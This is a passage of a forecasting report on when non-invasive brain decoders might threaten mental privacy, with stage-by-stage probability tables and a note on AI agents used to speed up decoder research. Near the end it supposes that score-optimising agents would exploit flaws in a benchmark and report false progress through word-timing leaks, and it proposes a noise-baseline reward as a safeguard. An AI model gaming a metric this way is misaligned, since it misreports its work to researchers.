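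Reassuring statements can go out of date quickly too. In 2023 the Texas team found that its decoder worked poorly on people it had not been trained on. Within two years, showing a new person 70 minutes of silent films was enough to transfer the decoder to them. A handful of forecasts that attracted press attention can't establish a reliable pattern, but they suggest being as sceptical of claims that an algorithm will never overcome a particular obstacle as of predicted dates for consumer devices.

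### What people expect now

Meta's researchers think the main need is more recorded data. Zhang and colleagues write that it could partially close the gap between Brain2Qwerty and implants. Meta has set up a $5 million fund for open brain datasets. If all of it went on scanning, at roughly $550 an hour, it would pay for about 9,000 hours of MEG. That is three times the higher of the two main estimates of how many hours accurate typing would need.

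Others think the sensor is the real limit. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* argues that a technique that needs a shielded room can't be used to read minds outside one. The two views are compatible because they concern different threats. More data could make typing decoders accurate in a laboratory (stage 2) without bringing surveillance by headset (stage 5) much closer.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay from MIT, predicts that neural interfaces that use AI will become routine in specialist clinics within a decade. It is mostly about implants and other medical devices, but warns that better models and sensors could weaken the practical barriers that protect mental privacy today. It describes a gradual danger, in which employers, insurers or governments introduce monitoring for safety or productivity and people get used to it. *Monitoring of brain states*, from the Swiss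 foundation GESDA, gives a slower timetable for portable devices. It predicts that such monitoring will become more common within 10 years, and that cheap portable scanners will give access to memory, mood and cognition within 25.

Forecasting sites give probabilities, but these come from few people. In December 2024, Manifold traders gave a 36% chance that a method would read thoughts very reliably by the end of 2030. That looks too high, even though the question also counts implants. A single bet of 500 units of play money once moved the probability from 54% to 68%. Traders gave 15% for 2030 on another Manifold question, *Will cheap, portable, general purpose non-invasive brain-computer interfaces be commercially available*.

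Users of another site, Metaculus, put the chance of telepathy before 2050 at 60% (exmateriae, 2024, *Will humans be able to communicate via telepathy before 2050?*). *When will Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI) reach smartphone-level market penetration?* (2024), also on Metaculus, has a median answer of 2066, with a middle range from 2046 to 2094. Only 32 people answered the telepathy question, and only five answered the other. The two forecasts are consistent, because two people in a laboratory could demonstrate telepathy decades before most people owned the equipment.

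### A ladder without dates

In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe five levels that brain interfaces might reach and illustrate the levels with a story about villagers who need to cross a river.

| Level | What the user could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| L1, commands | Choose "move" or "stop" for a robot | People with ALS used an EEG speller at home for up to 18 months |
| L2, language | Compose "Build a bridge here" | An implant user communicates freely at home by trying to speak |
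| L3, meaning | Convey that people must cross and boats must still pass, without choosing words | Gist decoding from fMRI is a starting point |
| L4, scenarios | Share an imagined scene as it unfolds | None yet |
| L5, two-way exchange | Receive an idea directly into the brain and refine it | Magnetic stimulation has sent single bits as flashes of light |

These levels measure how much users can express when they want to, so they don't correspond to the five stages of threat. A paralysed person could reach L2 with no loss of privacy. A headset that detects drowsiness is already a stage 1 threat, but it doesn't even reach L1 because the wearer isn't choosing to send anything.

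The description of L3 includes a useful test for private thought. Someone would look at a river scene and privately decide whether a boat should pass or stop. After the scene disappeared, the decoder would have to identify the decision. The person would then confirm it by choosing a picture, without knowing beforehand which picture stood for which decision. "Let the boat pass" and "stop the boat" have the same topic, so a decoder that recovered only the topic would be right half the time. Such distinctions matter because an observer would learn little from knowing that an employee was thinking about a strike but not whether the employee supported it.

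### Estimates for the five stages

The probabilities in this table are this report's own estimates. Each is the chance that the event will have happened by the end of the year shown, without surgery and with noise controls that rule out a leak.

| Stage | What would count as arrival | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten million people regularly wear devices that infer mental states from brain signals | 20% | 50% | 75% |
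| 2 | A decoder gets at most 10% of words wrong in new typed sentences, averaged over ten or more volunteers | 35% | 65% | 85% |
| 3 | A decoder recovers the gist of at least half the sentences that volunteers privately choose and silently say | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| 4 | In a blind test, a decoder recovers hidden facts from most people who are trying to resist | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | Ten million people wear devices that can recover the gist of their inner speech without calibration | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | 5% |

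**Stage 1** needs no scientific advance, so its threshold is a number of wearers. It still needs a device that people want to wear for hours, which is harder to predict than an accuracy score. If a large company put electrodes into popular earphones, ten million people could be wearing them within a year or two. Existing laws would probably not prevent this, since most allow data collection with consent.

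**Stage 2** depends mainly on hours of recording. The error rate has to fall from 39% to 10%, and accuracy was still improving when Meta ran out of data. Estimates of the recording time the encoder would need to get 95% of characters right range from about 300 hours to nearly 3,000, and a laboratory could record 300 hours in a few months. The chance of reaching Stage 2 by 2030 is still only 35%, because the error rate may level off before it reaches 10%, and an average over ten people has to include those whose signals are hard to decode.

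Decoding heard speech will take longer. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026), one of the latest attempts, still evaluates decoding by ranking 50 candidate words at known onset times.

**Stage 3** requires labels for thoughts that leave no outside record, and collecting them will probably take longer than building better decoders. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, from November 2026, shows how little a single trial reveals. In each of 12,000 trials, one man looked at a digit and silently said its name three times. A simple network identified the digit 22.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other digits, each trial gives about 0.1 of the 3.3 bits needed, so an observer would need more than 30 trials to be sure of one digit. Some of this information may come from seeing the digit, which stayed on the screen while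 he imagined saying it.

The estimate for 2035 is still 40% because fMRI decoders can work without being trained on labelled recordings of imagined speech. The Texas decoder was trained on heard stories and then recovered some of the meaning of imagined ones. To count as stage 3, its output would have to be closer to the volunteer's sentence than to any of 23 decoys in at least half of trials.

**Stage 4** adds an unwilling subject. The main obstacle is now resistance rather than calibration, since about an hour of film can be enough to calibrate a decoder. A decoder can't recover a fact that the person isn't thinking about, so a prisoner could resist by silently listing animals. Nobody can do that all day, so an interrogator could wait, but would also have to search hours of deliberate nonsense for the moment when the prisoner's concentration slipped.

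Attempts at stage 4 could harm people long before a decoder works. CBS News reports that an Indian court convicted a woman of murder in 2008 after an EEG allegedly showed that she knew how her former fiancé had been poisoned. Courts and police may use a test because they believe it works, even if it doesn't, so the table is a poor guide to when such misuse will happen.

### The calculation for stage 5

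For wearable devices to expose the inner speech of millions of people, four conditions must hold together. The chance of this is

P(sensor) × P(transfer | sensor) × P(inner speech | sensor and transfer) × P(adoption | all three)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor assumes that the earlier conditions have already come true.

| Condition | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wearable sensor works in daily life about as well as a shielded MEG scanner does now | 3% | 12% | 40% |
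| Given that, a decoder trained on other people works on new ones without calibration | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Given both, the decoder recovers the gist of unprompted inner speech | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Given all three, ten million people wear the device | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Product | 0.0015% | 0.15% | 4% |

For 2045, the calculation is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04. The sensor condition would take the longest to meet. Either OPMs, the room-temperature MEG sensors, would have to work without shielding, or the equipment for another method, such as photoacoustic imaging, would have to shrink from a dome of sensors to something people could wear.

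The estimated chance of transfer to new people by 2045 is 50%, even though it hardly works for imagined speech today. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison in which ten pretrained EEG models had to identify which of five options a person was imagining. When the models had not been trained on recordings from the people being tested, they scored between 20% and 29%, where guessing gives 20%. On another dataset, where the same people supplied both training and test recordings, the best model reached 61%. The estimate for 2045 is as high as 50% because a good wearable sensor would produce recordings from far more people than any laboratory can scan.

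This is an example of correlation between the conditions, and ignoring it would make the answer much too low. Suppose there is an even chance that progress will be fast or slow, and that each of four conditions has a 70% chance of coming true if it is fast and 10% if it is slow. Each condition then has a 40% chance overall. Treating them as independent gives

0.4⁴ = 2.6%

But if progress is fast, all four come true with a probability of 0.7⁴ = 24%, and if it is slow, they almost never do. The correct probability is the average of the two cases, about 12%, which is nearly five times as high. The factors in the table already allow for this because each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Someone who asked four experts separately for the chance of each condition and multiplied the answers would get too low a probability.

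Correlation can also lower the combined probability. If newspapers reported that a headset could read inner speech, many people would stop wearing it and governments might ban it. If that lowered the chance of adoption in 2045 from 50% to 20%, the combined probability would fall to 1.6%.

Transfer might also be unnecessary. A company that supplied both the headset and the podcasts could calibrate a decoder for each wearer without telling them. This would not meet the definition of stage 5, but it would have the same effect on privacy. If secret calibration raised the second factor to 80%, the result would be 6.4% for 2045 and about 0.5% for 2035. The main table therefore gives 5% for 2045 and "under 1%" for 2035. It does not give 0.0015% for 2030, because the chance of an overlooked route is higher than that.

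Detecting only whether wearers recognise a face or brand on a screen would be far easier. Existing EEG sensors can do this crudely, so this threat requires little improvement in sensors. The chance that ten million people will wear devices that do this, with or without their knowledge, is perhaps 10% by 2035 and 30% by 2045.

### How much could AI researchers speed this up?

Meta's work on Brain2Qwerty version 2 included a small trial of automated research. Three agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked independently to lower the system's error rate. They edited its code, ran experiments and kept the changes that worked. The Decoder reports that their improvements held up for every participant and clearly beat a standard optimisation method.

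The agents made useful but modest changes. They added label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence by training a network to be slightly less certain of the right answer, and modality dropout, which hides one kind of input at random during training so that the network learns to use the others. They also shortened the prompts. When the researchers gave them a more open-ended task, the agents rewrote large parts of the code and crashed most of the computing jobs. Meta's engineers chose the final settings themselves.

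That failure says little about 2030. Much stronger models have come out since Claude Opus 4.6, and crashing code is the kind of problem that better models tend to overcome. The more lasting limit is that software is only part of the work. If a project needs S years of software development, R years of recording and H years of hardware development, one after another, and AI makes the software work *a* times faster, the project takes

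T = S/a + R + H

Suppose a ten-year project needs four years of software work, three of recording and three of hardware work, one after another. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 3 + 3 = 6.4 years. Even if the software work took no time, the project would still take six years. If the three kinds of work happen at the same time, the slowest one determines when the project finishes, so speeding up the software work may not shorten the project at all.

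A better algorithm can reduce the recording time needed by learning more from each hour, as the pretrained decoder in *MEG-XL* seems to have done. If AI researchers found ways to cut the three years of recording to one, the project would take 4.4 years. The remaining recordings would still need volunteers, and a person can't listen to an hour of speech in less than an hour without changing the task.

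AI can help with scanners too. *MR physicist’s last exam pt.II* (2026), from the German university FAU, describes agents that write the magnetic pulse sequences for MRI scanners. Language models often wrote valid code that put a pulse in the wrong place and ruined the image, so the researchers gave them feedback from a physics check. They then let agents compete to find better imaging methods with no human involved. This could make scans faster or sharper, but no pulse sequence can make blood respond sooner to brain activity, and someone still has to build and test any new sensor.

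Agents that optimise a score will also exploit any flaw in it. An agent told to improve the leaky word decoder in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* could report steady progress just by getting better at using word timings. To prevent this, researchers could reward agents only for how much better the decoder scores with brain recordings than with noise.

The estimates for the five stages already assume that AI takes over most software work by about 2030. Without that assumption, the 2035 estimates would fall from 65% to about 50% for stage 2 and from 40% to about 30% for stage 3. Stage 5 would change less because it depends on the development of a suitable sensor. If AI were very good at designing hardware and raised the chance of such a sensor by 2045 from 40% to 60%, the product of the probabilities for stage 5 would rise from 4% to 6%.

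### Signs that should change these estimates

Each threshold below is well beyond what anyone has achieved. A result should count only if the same system scores close to chance when trained and tested on noise.

| Stage | Sign | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earphones that record EEG sell a million pairs in a year | 2030: from 20% to 50% |
| 2 | With 180 hours of data, Brain2Qwerty's encoder gets fewer than 15% of characters wrong | 2030: from 35% to 55% |
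| 3 | A decoder identifies a freely chosen, silently spoken digit from one attempt half the time, with no digit on the screen | 2035: from 40% to 60% |
| 4 | A decoder keeps 80% of its margin above chance while volunteers try to block it by naming animals | 2035: from 8% to 20% |
| 5 | An OPM helmet decodes typing in an ordinary office with under 35% of characters wrong, before any language model | 2045: from 5% to 10% |
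| 5 | A decoder identifies which of five words new people are imagining half the time, without calibration | 2045: from 5% to 8% |

An OPM helmet that worked in an office would bring the sensor factor for stage 5 close to 1, raising the chance to about 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 10%. If decoders also worked on new people without calibration, the chance would be about 20%.

Disappointing results should lower the estimates. If Brain2Qwerty's encoder still gets more than 18% of characters wrong with 180 hours of data, Meta's reported straight-line trend will no longer hold, and the stage 2 estimate for 2030 should fall to about 20%. If no unshielded OPM clearly beats EEG at decoding typing by 2035, the stage 5 estimate for 2045 should fall to 2% or less.

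Stage 3 is the hardest to track from headlines, because a higher score on cued words may only mean that the decoder has become better at detecting the cue. It would be more informative if a decoder passed the river test by correctly reporting at least 80 of 100 private decisions about whether the boat should pass. Guessing would get about 50 right and almost never reach 80.
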